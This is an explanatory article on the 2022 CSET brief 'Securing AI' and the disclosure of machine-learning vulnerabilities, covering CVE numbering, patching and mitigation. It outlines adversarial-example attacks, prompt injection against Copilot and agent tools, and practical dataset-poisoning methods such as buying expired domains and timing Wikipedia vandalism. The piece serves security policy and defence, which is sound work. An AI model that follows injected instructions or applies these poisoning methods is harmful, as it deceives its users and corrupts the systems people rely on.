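# "Securing AI": the 2022 CSET brief on disclosing vulnerabilities in machine learning

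## The brief and the disclosure process it wants to change

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure means reporting a security flaw privately to the people who can fix it, giving them time to do so, and then informing the public. Its customs developed over about forty years for programs that people write line by line. In machine learning (ML), a training procedure instead adjusts a model's parameters until the model matches patterns in data. In *Securing AI* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Wyatt Hoffman argue that flaws in such models call for different customs.

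Lohn and Hoffman wrote "Securing AI", a 13-page policy brief published in March 2022 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research organisation at Georgetown University that studies the security effects of new technologies. At the time, Lohn was a senior fellow in CSET's CyberAI Project and Hoffman was a research fellow there. Hoffman was later posted to the US State Department. The brief is meant for people who discover vulnerabilities, people who write disclosure guidance, and the wider ML security community.

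### How ordinary disclosure works

*The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) gives a fair picture of ordinary practice, and Lohn and Hoffman also use it for comparison. It was published by CERT/CC, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which has coordinated disclosures since 1988 and still revises the guide online. The guide defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate a stated or implied security policy. An ML vulnerability is a weakness of this kind in a machine-learning system, whether in the model, the training data or the surrounding software.

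Suppose a researcher finds that a photo viewer never checks the length of an image's caption, so an overlong caption spills into the computer's memory and runs an attacker's code. CERT/CC usually advises against keeping quiet, which leaves the flaw open for others to exploit, and against publishing at once, which tells attackers about it before a fix exists.

A researcher who finds a vulnerability usually reports it privately to the vendor, the company or group that makes and maintains the product. CERT/CC, which coordinates disclosures, asks for the exact version affected, how the researcher found the flaw, its likely impact, any deadline for publication, and a proof-of-concept exploit (a working demonstration of an attack that uses the flaw). Ideally the report also suggests a fix. If the vendor doesn't respond within about two weeks, the researcher can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC,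 which typically publishes the vulnerability within 45 days of first trying to reach the vendor.

A report like this depends on the flaw being in a particular version of a product, and on the product having an owner. CERT/CC has already dealt with a flaw that did not meet these conditions. It warned in a public note that attackers can cause misclassification in every classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) trained by gradient descent, a common method of fitting a model through many small adjustments. In *Why We Wrote This Guide*, CERT/CC asks whom it could have coordinated with. The inventors of gradient descent are not the ones who put it into products, and it is hard to find out which products contain such a classifier.

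Once the vendor has a report, it checks that the claim is valid, ranks it against other work and looks for the root cause. In the photo viewer, the cause is one missing check, and the repair may be one line of code. CERT/CC warns vendors not to block only the behaviour that the proof of concept triggers, because other inputs may reach the same mistake. That advice relies on there being a mistake to find, but a model that misreads a picture may contain no faulty line. Lohn and Hoffman write that with ML there is "rarely a simple and localized programming error".

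Next the vendor develops a patch, a change to the product that removes the vulnerability. According to CERT/CC's *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the vendor tells the researcher when the patch will be ready, and the researcher agrees to publish on the same day and may test the patch beforehand. Waiting to publish gives the vendor time to fix the vulnerability, so the researcher has much less reason to wait when no fix is coming.

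CERT/CC acknowledges that some vulnerabilities are hard to fix. A fix can mean redesigning the product, and CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes remediation as "ideally a software patch", which leaves room for other measures. One alternative is a mitigation, which makes a vulnerability harder to exploit or less harmful without removing it. As evidence that guidance relies heavily on patches, Lohn and Hoffman quote a statement in CERT/CC's guide that a vendor who learns of a vulnerability will usually fix it. In the online edition, that statement appears under the heading "Mitigate What You Cannot Fix". Lohn and Hoffman grant that the guide covers mitigations, but they object that it treats them as the fallback, when for ML they should come first.

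The vendor and the researcher compare drafts of their advisories, then both publish on the agreed day. The advisories carry a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier, the public catalogue number that security teams use to track a known vulnerability. Some vendors are authorized to assign these numbers themselves; otherwise the vendor or the researcher requests one. The US government's National Vulnerability Database then adds information such as a severity score.

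The rest of the work falls to the user, meaning the person or organisation that runs or relies on the system, including its security team. CERT/CC's *Deployer Vulnerability Response Process* has the user scan for affected systems, test the patch, schedule its installation, perhaps on only some of the machines at first, and monitor the result. A scanner compares each system's configuration with a database of known vulnerabilities and reports the matches, without attacking anything. Under CERT/CC's *Deployment*, disclosure is not over until a fix is in place, but many users never install one. Vendors of hosted services can often avoid this problem because they run the software themselves and can apply the fix directly.

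Scanning works because copies of a program are alike. Security teams find vulnerable machines by version number, and they check that nobody has tampered with a patch by comparing its cryptographic hash, a digital fingerprint, with the one the vendor published. These methods fail for models that adapt to their users, because the copies no longer match. CERT/CC distinguishes between a product and an instance, which it compares to a model of car and one particular car. Coordinated disclosure repairs products, but a badly configured server can be a vulnerable instance of a sound product. Lohn and Hoffman in effect expect ML to produce many more flaws in individual instances, which no vendor can repair once for everybody.

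### Four kinds of attack

Lohn and Hoffman list several ways to attack an ML system:

- altering its inputs so that an otherwise well-behaved system errs;
- tampering with the model or its training data;
- stealing the model or the training data;
- exploiting bugs in ML software to gain access to the computers that run it.

Most of these appear in Lohn (2020), *Hacking AI*, an earlier CSET primer for policymakers. Its best-known demonstration uses an adversarial example, an input altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model misread it. Lohn gave a common image classifier a photograph of Healy Hall, a building at Georgetown. The classifier labelled it a castle with 85.8 percent confidence, a reasonable label, since it had no category for universities. He then altered the picture in small steps using a method called projected gradient descent. Each step uses the model's parameters to calculate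 which way to shift each pixel to make a chosen wrong label more likely, then brings any pixel that has changed too much back within a fixed limit. The finished picture looks the same to a person, but the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9 percent confidence.

Each of Lohn's versions of the attack took at most 20 lines of code and ran in about a second. He had an exact copy of the model, but he expects the doctored picture would also have a good chance of fooling classifiers he had no copy of. Getting them to output "triceratops" in particular would be harder.

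Data poisoning is tampering with training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Lohn's example is an antivirus program that keeps learning from the files it encounters. Without breaking into the antivirus company, an attacker can distribute a harmless program that resembles planned malware. The antivirus program learns that such code is safe and may later let the malware through.

Attackers can steal models and data just as indirectly. Someone who records enough of a model's inputs and outputs can build a close copy of it. Models also tend to be overconfident about cases they were trained on, so an unusually confident answer about a patient can reveal that their medical record was in the training data.

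Bugs in ML software are different because, like the photo viewer bug, they are programming mistakes in a particular version that a patch can remove. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* (2021), James Dempsey and Andrew Grotto of Stanford University include such traditional software flaws among the threats to AI. They note that TensorFlow, a library of code for building models, already had a vulnerability with a CVE identifier. Ordinary disclosure handles such cases well, and the argument of *Securing AI* applies mainly to the other attacks.

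### The argument of the brief

Lohn and Hoffman start from four differences between ML vulnerabilities and ordinary ones:

1. Patching may be more difficult. Repairs are often partial, and they can be expensive or make the model perform worse.
2. Many ML systems are "inherently vulnerable", the brief's term for systems with vulnerabilities that the vendor knows of but cannot or will not fix.
3. A vulnerability can be specific to one user, because many models adapt to a user's voice, face or network.
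4. Proof-of-concept exploits are less useful in practice, because attacks that succeed in a laboratory often fail outside it.

"Securing AI" makes two forecasts. The security community should expect slower and imperfect fixes, since good patches may not exist and a single patch may not suit models that differ from user to user. It should also expect responsibility for mitigation and repair to move from vendors towards users, whose systems the vendor cannot secure.

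Four recommendations follow. The brief does not tie each one to a numbered difference, but its reasoning makes the connections fairly plain:

- *Improve risk assessment.* Fixes cost performance, and a defence against one attack can open the way to another, so users need to know which weakness they can best afford.
- *Develop mitigations beyond patching.* Where patches are poor or missing, redundant sensors or more careful collection of data may still limit the harm.
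- *Inform and empower users and security managers.* A warning that goes only to a vendor with no fix to offer protects nobody.
- *Prioritise proof-of-concept exploits.* A version number will not show whether a tailored model is vulnerable, so users may have to attack their own systems to find out. Unreliable exploits also make this code less dangerous to release.

The advice on risk assessment, mitigation and notice to users depends mostly on patches being scarce or costly, so it would be weaker if models became easy to repair. The advice on exploits could still hold if patching improved, but it would be weaker if attacks on ML became reliable, because publishing working attack code would then be as dangerous as it is for ordinary software.

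Lohn and Hoffman reached their list by considering how existing disclosure policies would apply to a set of "prototypical" ML vulnerabilities. The policies they cite include the CERT guide and the procedures the US and British governments use to decide whether to reveal flaws their own agencies have found. The brief contains no new experiments, survey or case data. It also does not set out the prototypes and policies side by side, so readers cannot repeat the comparison and have to judge the argument by its examples, which come from other people's research and a few incidents.

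"Securing AI" acknowledges that its list of four differences is not exhaustive and that each has exceptions. For instance, Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in computer hardware whose fixes came slowly and made machines run slower, so awkward repairs are not unique to ML. The brief also says it was too early to tell whether ML vulnerabilities would do as much damage as ordinary ones have. It appeared some months before ChatGPT and, apart from a mention of the language model GPT-3, deals mostly with image classifiers, face recognition and systems that monitor networks for suspicious behaviour.

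### What others had already proposed

Lohn had already written in *Hacking AI* that ML vulnerabilities often cannot be patched the way traditional software vulnerabilities can, and he had compared them to hardware flaws. There he gave advice on where it is safe to use ML and how to build systems that keep working when one part fails.

In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Spring, Householder, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) had already run a thought experiment about assigning CVE identifiers to flaws in machine learning, both in finished models and in the general algorithms behind them. Dempsey and Grotto report that the group thought identifiers more feasible for models, which usually have an owner, than for algorithms that are widely used and have no owner, and that it made no strong recommendation.

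Dempsey and Grotto went further in their working paper of November 2021, four months before the brief. They wanted organisations to amend or interpret their disclosure policies to expressly cover training data, algorithms and models, without waiting for the CVE system to adapt. They also wrote that coordinated disclosure assumes that vulnerabilities can be fixed, but an ML developer may have no remedy however long the researcher delays publication. Managing AI vulnerabilities might therefore mean limiting their impact, and withdrawing a model or never deploying it might be the best course more often than with ordinary software.

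So the case for mitigation over patching had already been made. *Securing AI* adds the argument about models tailored to their users, the call for more exploit code, and a stronger emphasis on warning users directly. It also differs in tone. Lohn and Hoffman call ML vulnerabilities "often fundamentally different" from ordinary ones, while Dempsey (2021), in *Managing the Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Artificial Intelligence*, a short article about the working paper, wanted people to treat AI risks as extensions of other digital risks unless someone proves otherwise. The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, since Dempsey and Grotto accept that the lack of fixes changes the process, and Lohn and Hoffman thanked Dempsey, among others, for feedback. But it affects whether one starts with the ordinary rules and a few exceptions or with new priorities.

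In July 2022 CSET and Stanford held a workshop on how far standard cybersecurity processes can handle AI vulnerabilities. Vendors have been slow even to name AI in their disclosure policies. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 264 AI vendors and found that 36 percent had no established disclosure policy and only 18 percent mentioned AI risks.

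## Testing which systems are affected and releasing exploit code

A security team that learns of a vulnerability has to find out which of its systems have it. For ordinary software, the team looks up version numbers. Lohn and Hoffman expect that method to fail for many ML systems, and they want researchers to release more working attack code so that users can test their systems directly.

### When copies of a model differ

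Lohn and Hoffman's main example of a model that adapts to its user is a phone that unlocks when it recognises its owner's face. A deceptive image might fool one phone and have no effect on another, even though both started with the same model.

Both phones would show the same version number, so a security team couldn't use it to tell which one is vulnerable. Cryptographic hashes don't help either, because a hash changes whenever any part of a file changes. Two adapted models have different hashes even if both are sound, so the vendor has no single correct value to publish. Lohn and Hoffman conclude that this makes it harder to identify vulnerable users, write one patch that suits them all, and confirm that the patch worked. They add that some organisations may need larger security teams as a result.

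A scanner can, however, find phones with one real face-unlocking flaw by checking their software version. Apple's *About the security content of iOS 13* (2019) lists a vulnerability in Face ID, the iPhone's face-unlock system, that might let a three-dimensional model built to look like the phone's owner unlock the phone. Apple fixed this "by improving Face ID machine learning models" and sent the improvement to the iPhone X and later phones in an ordinary system update. The flaw has an identifier, CVE-2019-8760. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019), an entry in the database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists all versions before iOS 13 as affected.

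An attacker had to build a different head for each victim, but the weakness was in something all the phones shared. The Face ID case is therefore evidence against the broad form of Lohn and Hoffman's claim, that tailoring systems to individual users stops a vendor from fixing them all at once. Some weaknesses could still arise only from the way a system adapts to one user. Apple gave no details of what it changed, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the update protected every owner equally well.

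The claim is weakest for hosted models, where many customers send requests to one model on the vendor's computers. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-26129* and *CVE-2026-42824* describe two flaws in its Copilot assistants. Microsoft had already dealt with both and told users they didn't need to do anything. Customers of such a service have no version number to look up and don't need one.

Tailoring matters more when a company further trains a model that someone else released. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, mention the Llama language models, which others have adapted for medical use. They recommend recording the exact identifier of any model that a company reuses, so that people can trace a weakness from the original to the models built from it. A version number would still narrow the search, but someone would have to test each of those models to see whether it has the same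 weakness.

### A vulnerability in every classifier

On 19 March 2020, CERT/CC published a note, VU#425163, declaring that the training method gradient descent is itself vulnerable, so the weakness is not specific to any user. According to the note, an attacker who can interact with a model trained this way can always fool it. The effort required ranges from seconds to weeks of ordinary computing time and falls as the attacker's access increases.

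The note also gives a formal definition. A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and a set of parameters θ and produces a label. Training looks for the θ that makes the average loss, a measure of how wrong the labels are, as small as possible. Finding the very best θ for a neural network is usually impractical, so developers use stochastic gradient descent to reach a good enough set of parameters, written θ̂. The network is vulnerable because an attacker can take an input x with the label y and find another input x′ such that:

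- the difference between x and x′ is smaller than some arbitrary ε;
- f(θ̂, x′) has an arbitrarily different label, y′.

The definition doesn't specify how large ε may be. It can't hold for every ε, however small, because a neural network's scores normally change continuously with its input, so an input labeled by a clear margin will keep its label if the change is small enough. Anyone testing a model therefore has to choose an ε, and the same model can pass at one value and fail at a larger one. Checking whether a phone runs iOS 13 requires no such choice.

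CERT/CC gives three examples of the damage. Attackers can make speech recognition produce a transcript of their choosing, or wear specially made glasses frames so that a face recogniser identifies them as someone else. Researchers made Tesla's Autopilot change lanes on a closed road by putting stickers on the surface.

CERT/CC did not notify any vendors because its note describes the problem in general, not a specific instance of it. Vendors also tend not to reveal which ML algorithms they use. That secrecy makes scanning harder even when every copy of a product is identical, and it may be a more common obstacle than tailoring. In the note, CERT/CC advises users to test their models against known attacks and names three public libraries of attack code: CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolkit. It gave this advice two years before Lohn and Hoffman called for more published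 exploits.

### Scoring and numbering the flaw

CERT/CC left the note's severity fields blank. Later that year, three of its four authors filled them in as part of the thought experiment in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*. They used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates technical severity from 0 to 10 on the basis of eight choices:

| Metric | Choice | Reason |
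|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | An attacker could force the error remotely |
| Attack complexity | Low | Software can automate the attack |
| Privileges required | None | The attacker may not need to log in |
| User interaction | None | The victim doesn't have to do anything |
| Scope | Changed | Fooling the model can change what a car or robot does |
| Confidentiality | None | Left out of the worst case |
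| Integrity | High | The model gives wrong answers |
| Availability | High | A misled car could crash |

The CVSS score is 10.0, the maximum, even with no loss of confidentiality. Spring and colleagues thought this was probably unreasonable and suspected that CVSS was at fault. CVSS scores are based on the "reasonable worst case", which is hard to determine for an algorithm that could be in almost any product.

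The Face ID flaw shows how scoring changes when the scorer knows the product. Tenable's *CVE-2019-8760* (2019) gives the flaw the highest rating for loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but the total is only 6.8 because an attacker must have the phone in hand and the damage doesn't spread beyond the component under attack.

Spring and colleagues then asked whether the gradient descent flaw should have a CVE identifier. Under the rules of the time, an issue should count as a vulnerability if it violates a product's security policy, and a limit on the rate of wrong answers might be such a policy. Under another rule, all affected products should share one identifier when there is no secure way to use the underlying technology, and nobody knew a secure way to train a model by gradient descent. MD5, a method of computing hashes, was a precedent because it has its own identifier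 for a flaw that lets attackers make two files with the same hash. Spring and colleagues concluded that, by the letter of the rules, the gradient descent flaw deserved an identifier.

Many of CERT/CC's analysts disagreed. They preferred to call it a weakness, a type of mistake that can lead to vulnerabilities in particular products, and to record it in a separate catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration. Nobody owns gradient descent, and not every model built with it takes input from attackers. Many organisations also require their staff to promptly fix anything with a CVE identifier, which they couldn't do here. The paper left the dispute unresolved.

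"Securing AI" also considered giving identifiers to individual trained models, using the example of a T-shirt whose pattern hid the wearer from two widely used object detectors. This allowed more specific advice, such as switching to infrared cameras, which are harder to fool with a printed shirt. But people had rebuilt and adapted both detectors many times, so tracking all the versions would be a large job. Every model would also have at least one open vulnerability when it was released.

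The CVE Program, which runs the catalogue, later wrote rules that leave room for such flaws. Its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) forbid refusing an identifier just because a product uses machine learning. They recommend assigning one even when the case is doubtful or no fix exists. But under another rule, evading a detector doesn't normally count as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claims to detect that pattern. An altered file that slips past an ML antivirus program might therefore get no identifier. A newer edition of the rules took effect on 25 August 2026.

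In practice, the CVE Program has concentrated on the software around models. According to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2025), a working group had drafted guidance by October 2025 on when flaws in AI systems should get identifiers. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models rather than in the models themselves.

The chipmaker NVIDIA, which also releases AI models, takes a firmer position. *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that all machine learning is susceptible to adversarial examples, so giving each model a CVE number would only repeat what is already known. NVIDIA instead places the fault in applications that fail to control access or detect malicious queries. It makes one exception, for models that someone has deliberately poisoned during training. CVE-2019-8760 only partly fits this argument, because it names Apple's operating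 system, as NVIDIA would want, but Apple made the fix in the models.

The analysts' preference has largely prevailed for prompt injection, an attack in which a language model follows instructions in text it should treat only as data. CIRCL's *CWE-1427* reproduces the weakness entry for it, according to which the model often cannot distinguish malicious instructions from others. Particular products with the weakness still get CVE identifiers. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists one from 2026 for a set of Amazon tools for AI agents, and users remove the vulnerability by upgrading to version 0.8.5. Users can identify affected copies by version number because Amazon could fix the code around the model.

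### How unreliable the exploits are

Lohn and Hoffman argue that attack code for ML is less dangerous than it looks because it is brittle and often assumes access that a real attacker would have to gain. In their example, someone paints a pattern on a mobile missile launcher to hide it from an image-recognition system. The pattern has to keep working as the angle and the light change. The system may detect the launcher if even one frame shows it at a badly shaded angle.

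Suppose that the pattern fools the system in 99 percent of frames and that each frame is independent of the others. Over 300 frames, or about ten seconds of video, the chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.99³⁰⁰, roughly 5 percent. The missile launcher is close to the worst case for an attacker because it has to stay hidden in every frame. By the same arithmetic, an attacker who needs to succeed only once, using a trick that works on 1 percent of attempts, has about a 95 percent chance of doing so in 300 attempts. An unreliable exploit can therefore be quite dangerous if attempts take few resources and nobody notices the failures.

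Spring and colleagues give another reason to doubt laboratory attacks. Researchers often study an attacker who may change an input only slightly, as measured by a mathematical norm such as the largest change to any one pixel. They choose this limit partly because it makes the problem tractable. In computer security, a threat model usually describes what attackers have done or could actually do. Someone who has gained permission to alter a file can usually alter all of it, and has little reason to stop at changes too small to see.

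This only partly supports Lohn and Hoffman. Laboratory attackers often have an exact copy of the model and perfect conditions, which makes them stronger than real attackers, but they also accept a limit that real attackers can ignore. A laboratory success rate could therefore overestimate or underestimate the danger in the field.

### Whether to publish the code

Lohn and Hoffman want more proof-of-concept exploits published because users need them for testing and attackers will find them less useful. These reasons are in tension, because an exploit too unreliable to help an attacker may also be too unreliable to show a defender whether a system is vulnerable.

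The best reply is that the defender controls access and conditions. A company testing its own face recogniser can give the attack code full access to the model, hold the lighting steady and run the test thousands of times. It can also bypass the camera and feed images directly to the model. An attacker at the door may get one attempt with a printed picture. The company can therefore learn from code that may be nearly useless to the attacker.

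This works well for models that outsiders can't easily reach, but much less well for a public chatbot, where an attacker can type the same things as a customer, or for a model that anyone can download. Spring and colleagues note that attackers can succeed just by sending a model queries and studying its answers. Tailoring models to individual users makes the problem worse, because a fixed deceptive image made for one user's model may not work on another's. To test many models, the code has to create a new attack for each one, which also makes it more useful to attackers.

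An exploit's failure is also weak evidence that a system is safe. CERT/CC warns that some defences that preprocess data stop working once the attacker knows about them. An exploit written before such a defence existed might fail against it, even though an attacker who adapted the code would get through.

Spring and colleagues cited a count of more than 1,900 papers on adversarial examples since 2014. They described a "zero notification paradigm" in which researchers publish attacks without first warning the people who develop or use the algorithm. They were almost certain that this custom would conflict with coordinated disclosure once the attacks affected widely used products, and they doubted that academics, who are under pressure to publish quickly, would agree to wait.

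Publishing without notice does little harm when the attack is on gradient descent in general, since there is no vendor to warn and no patch to wait for. It can do more when the attack works on a named product whose vendor could act. Lohn and Hoffman don't ask researchers to skip the warning, but they say little about when researchers should release the code. Releasing more of the same research code wouldn't necessarily meet their aim, because security teams need code that they can run on their own systems, under conditions like those an attacker would face.

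Bieringer and colleagues suggest a compromise they call disclosure datasets. Organisations would collect harmful inputs and share them in batches, which would give vendors time to restrict access or strengthen other protections. Everyone could then use the shared inputs in the next round of testing.

Recipients of vulnerability reports now have another reason to want exploits. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July, speakers described a flood of AI-written reports, some with fabricated evidence, and asked reporters to include a credible proof of concept. The speakers were mostly discussing flaws in ordinary software. Reporters can also meet this request by sending the code to the vendor privately, so it does little to support publishing the code.

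### The Copilot flaw of 2025

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, provides a test case from a deployed product. According to *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a post on Norton's user forum, researchers at Aim Labs devised an attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers in May. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, was a form of prompt injection that could let an outsider obtain information over the network. Microsoft published the identifier on 11 June and rated the flaw's severity 9.3, or critical.

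Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists the choices behind that score. The attack works over a network, has low complexity, and requires no login and no action by the victim. Spring and colleagues had made the same four choices for their imagined worst case. In CVSS, low complexity means that an attacker can expect repeatable success. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that ML exploits are too brittle to matter, though the rating is a judgement and not a measured success rate. The record also marks exploit code as "unproven", which means that no code is available or the attack is only theoretical.

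Nobody is known to have used the flaw against a customer. exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists it as neither exploited nor publicly disclosed beforehand. Microsoft fixed the flaw before publishing it, so the lack of known victims is better evidence that private reporting works than that the exploit was weak. Lohn and Hoffman could still count this as another ML attack that did no real-world damage.

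The case also fits poorly with the advice to release more attack code. If Aim Labs had published a working exploit in January, customers could have tested Copilot and perhaps restricted its use, but they couldn't have repaired a model that runs on Microsoft's servers. Attackers would have had about four months to use the same code before Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, after which customers had nothing left to test.

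## Choosing between a patch, a mitigation and accepting the risk

A security team that finds a vulnerable system can repair it, protect it in some other way, or keep using it and accept the risk. Lohn and Hoffman expect good repairs to be hard to find for ML systems.

### Why known flaws stay unfixed

Lohn and Hoffman give four reasons a vendor might leave a known flaw in place. There may be no complete fix, retraining the model may cost too much, a more secure model may perform too badly, or a defence against one attack may make another easier.

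Spectre and Meltdown are one precedent from ordinary computing. Another is old software that vendors no longer support, whose users accept the risk of running it. Britain's National Health Service was badly exposed to the 2017 WannaCry attack because it relied on Windows XP systems that had no patch for a known vulnerability. Lohn and Hoffman expect ML users to be in this position more often, even with new products.

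### What a partial fix costs in accuracy

The brief's main numerical example is the winning entry in a competition to defend image classifiers against adversarial examples. According to Lohn and Hoffman, its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 percent, it needed additional training on over a billion images, and attacks still worked more than half the time. They cite *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which supports some but not all of these claims.

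Xie and colleagues used adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples to make it harder to fool. They altered each batch of photographs with projected gradient descent, the method Lohn used on his picture of Healy Hall. They ran it for 30 steps and let it change each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 256. They then trained the model to label the altered photographs correctly. In some versions they also added "denoising blocks", which smooth out the spurious signals an attack produces inside the network.

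| Model | Clean images, normal training | Clean images, adversarial training | Strongest attack, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 78.91% | 62.32% | 39.2% |
| Network with denoising blocks | 79.08% | 65.30% | 42.6% |

The fall from 79 to 62 percent therefore applies to the standard network. The version with denoising blocks lost about 14 points instead of 17. The competition winner was another network, and the paper does not report its accuracy on clean images. It scored 50.6 percent against 48 attackers, with an image counted only if the model correctly classified every attacker's version of it. The runner-up scored 40.8 percent and the third-placed entry 8.6 percent.

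The denoising network misread 57.4 percent of pictures under the strongest attack, but it also misread 34.7 percent without an attack, so the claim that attacks worked more than half the time also needs care. If every picture it read correctly under attack was one it also read correctly when clean, the attack spoiled 22.7 of the 65.3 percent that the network could read, or about 35 percent of them. That is still a partial fix, as Lohn and Hoffman argue, but a better one than their wording suggests. The attacker in this test also had full access to the network and took 2,000 steps over each picture.

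The figure of a billion images is not in the paper. Xie and colleagues went through a set of about 1.28 million images 110 times, or roughly 141 million images in total. The total passes a billion only if one counts the intermediate versions from all 30 steps, which brings it to about 4.2 billion. The paper does confirm that the defence needed far more computation, since those steps made training take about 30 times as much as usual.

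### What retraining costs

Lohn and Hoffman add that retraining may not be feasible for very large models. They give the example of a bug in GPT-3, which they say OpenAI did not consider critical enough to justify the estimated $4.6 million cost of retraining.

OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), describes a bug in the filter that was meant to remove from the training data any text that also appeared in the tests the developers planned to use. Some of the overlap remained, so the model might score too well on questions it had already seen, but the bug gave an attacker nothing to exploit. The developers wrote that retraining the model was unfeasible because of the cost, and they measured the effect of the remaining overlap instead.

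The $4.6 million figure comes from Li (2020) rather than from the paper's account of the bug, which gives no price. Li's post, *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, is on the website of Lambda, a company that rents out computing power. Li estimated that one training run would take a single graphics processor 355 years, and multiplied that time by Lambda's price of $1.50 an hour.

Xie and colleagues trained the standard image classifier on 128 of the same processors for about 52 hours, which would cost roughly $10,000 at the same price. Adversarial training would cost 30 times as much, which many companies could still afford. The cost of retraining is therefore a good reason to leave a flaw in a very large model, but a weak one for a classifier of this size, where the loss of accuracy matters more.

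### When one defence helps another attack

The fourth reason is the least familiar from ordinary software. Lohn and Hoffman imagine a defence that stops attackers from altering an image to hide a tank but makes it easier to trick a model into detecting tanks that aren't there. They conclude that ignoring a patch may sometimes be the best decision. Neither of the two papers they cite tests this example, but both find similar conflicts.

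Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one kind of attack unavoidably conflicts with robustness to another in one simple task. A classifier must predict whether a label y is +1 or −1 from one strong clue, which usually equals y, and many weak clues, each of which varies randomly around yη, where η is a small number. One attacker may shift every clue by up to 2η. The other may make changes that add up to 2, and can apply them all to the strong clue.

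Suppose the label is +1 and the first attacker lowers every weak clue by 2η. Now suppose the label is −1 and the other attacker reverses the strong clue. In both cases, the weak clues centre on −η and the strong clue usually points to +1. The cases look exactly alike, so no classifier can tell them apart. Averaged over both attacks, any classifier must be wrong at least half the time, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

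The conflict was milder for real pictures, which are more complicated. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs, models trained against several kinds of alteration usually had 5 to 10 percent more error than models trained against just one. But one digit classifier trained against three kinds of alteration seemed to resist them only until Tramèr and Boneh switched to attacks that don't rely on gradients, which reduced its accuracy to 52 percent. Training had made the gradients useless to an attacker without making the model much harder to fool.

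*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model trained to ignore small changes may also ignore changes that matter. In one example, altering 20 pixels turned a handwritten 3 into a 5, but excessively robust models still read it as a 3.

Tramèr and colleagues also tested a defence with a mathematical guarantee. For 87 percent of the test digits, the model was certain to give the original, correct label as long as no pixel changed by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers stayed within that limit but changed what the digits looked like to people. The model's label matched human readers' answers for 60 percent of the digits altered by a program and only 12 percent of those altered by hand, because the guarantee made it keep the original label even when people saw a different digit.

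A limit of 0.4 is very generous. The experiment also used only simple digits, because nobody had yet trained strongly robust models for harder images. The two papers show that a defence can expose a model to another attack, but not that it usually does, so a team would have to test its patched model against the attacks it cares about.

### Protecting the system around the model

Lohn and Hoffman suggest three kinds of mitigation: preprocessing inputs, adding independent or redundant sensors, and collecting inputs or training data in ways that make tampering harder. They also want research on models that perform less well but are highly secure.

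Preprocessing might mean smoothing a picture to try to erase an attacker's changes. It takes little work because nobody has to retrain the model, but CERT/CC warned that it can fail against an attacker who knows about it. Xie and colleagues describe how an attacker with full access can approximate the effect of the preprocessing and account for it when calculating which pixels to change. In 2020, CERT/CC considered adversarial training the only well-tested defence. It advised combining this with defence in depth, meaning several layers of protection around the model, because adversarial training alone guaranteed nothing.

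Other mitigations depend much more on where people use the system. For a T-shirt whose pattern hides its wearer from object detectors, Spring and colleagues point out in *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* that an operator could change the surroundings, the sensor, the software that processes the image before or after the model, or the tools that monitor the system. They suggest, for example, requiring everyone to wear a uniform and having people enforce the rule. That could work inside a factory, but not for a car that has to detect pedestrians whatever they are wearing.

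Infrared cameras would suit more places than uniforms, but they would also require a detector trained on infrared images, so the operator would have to replace much of the system. The vendor of a general-purpose detector can't choose between uniforms and infrared cameras for its customers, which supports Lohn and Hoffman's view that users will have to do more of the work.

### Keeping poisoned data out

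The best evidence for careful data collection comes from data poisoning, where ordinary disclosure also worked fairly well in one case. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two ways to get harmful material into datasets used to train large models.

Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures later. If a domain name expires before then, an attacker can buy it and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01 percent of the images in either of two popular datasets for $60. They did not poison the real datasets, but simulated the attack on their own computers. By replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025 percent of a dataset, they succeeded 60 percent of the time in making a model misclassify a chosen image.

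Their other attack uses Wikipedia, which regularly publishes snapshots of all its articles. The snapshot process copies articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can vandalise a page shortly before it is copied. Even if editors soon undo the damage, it stays in the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could poison up to 6.5 percent of English Wikipedia's articles this way, if nobody blocked the accounts involved or limited their edits.

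Carlini and colleagues told the maintainers of ten datasets about the expired domains and recommended publishing a cryptographic hash of each original picture. A developer's download program can then discard any picture that has changed. Six of the datasets now include hashes, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download program. They also notified Wikipedia and suggested that it randomise the order of its snapshots or hold each one back while editors review recent changes.

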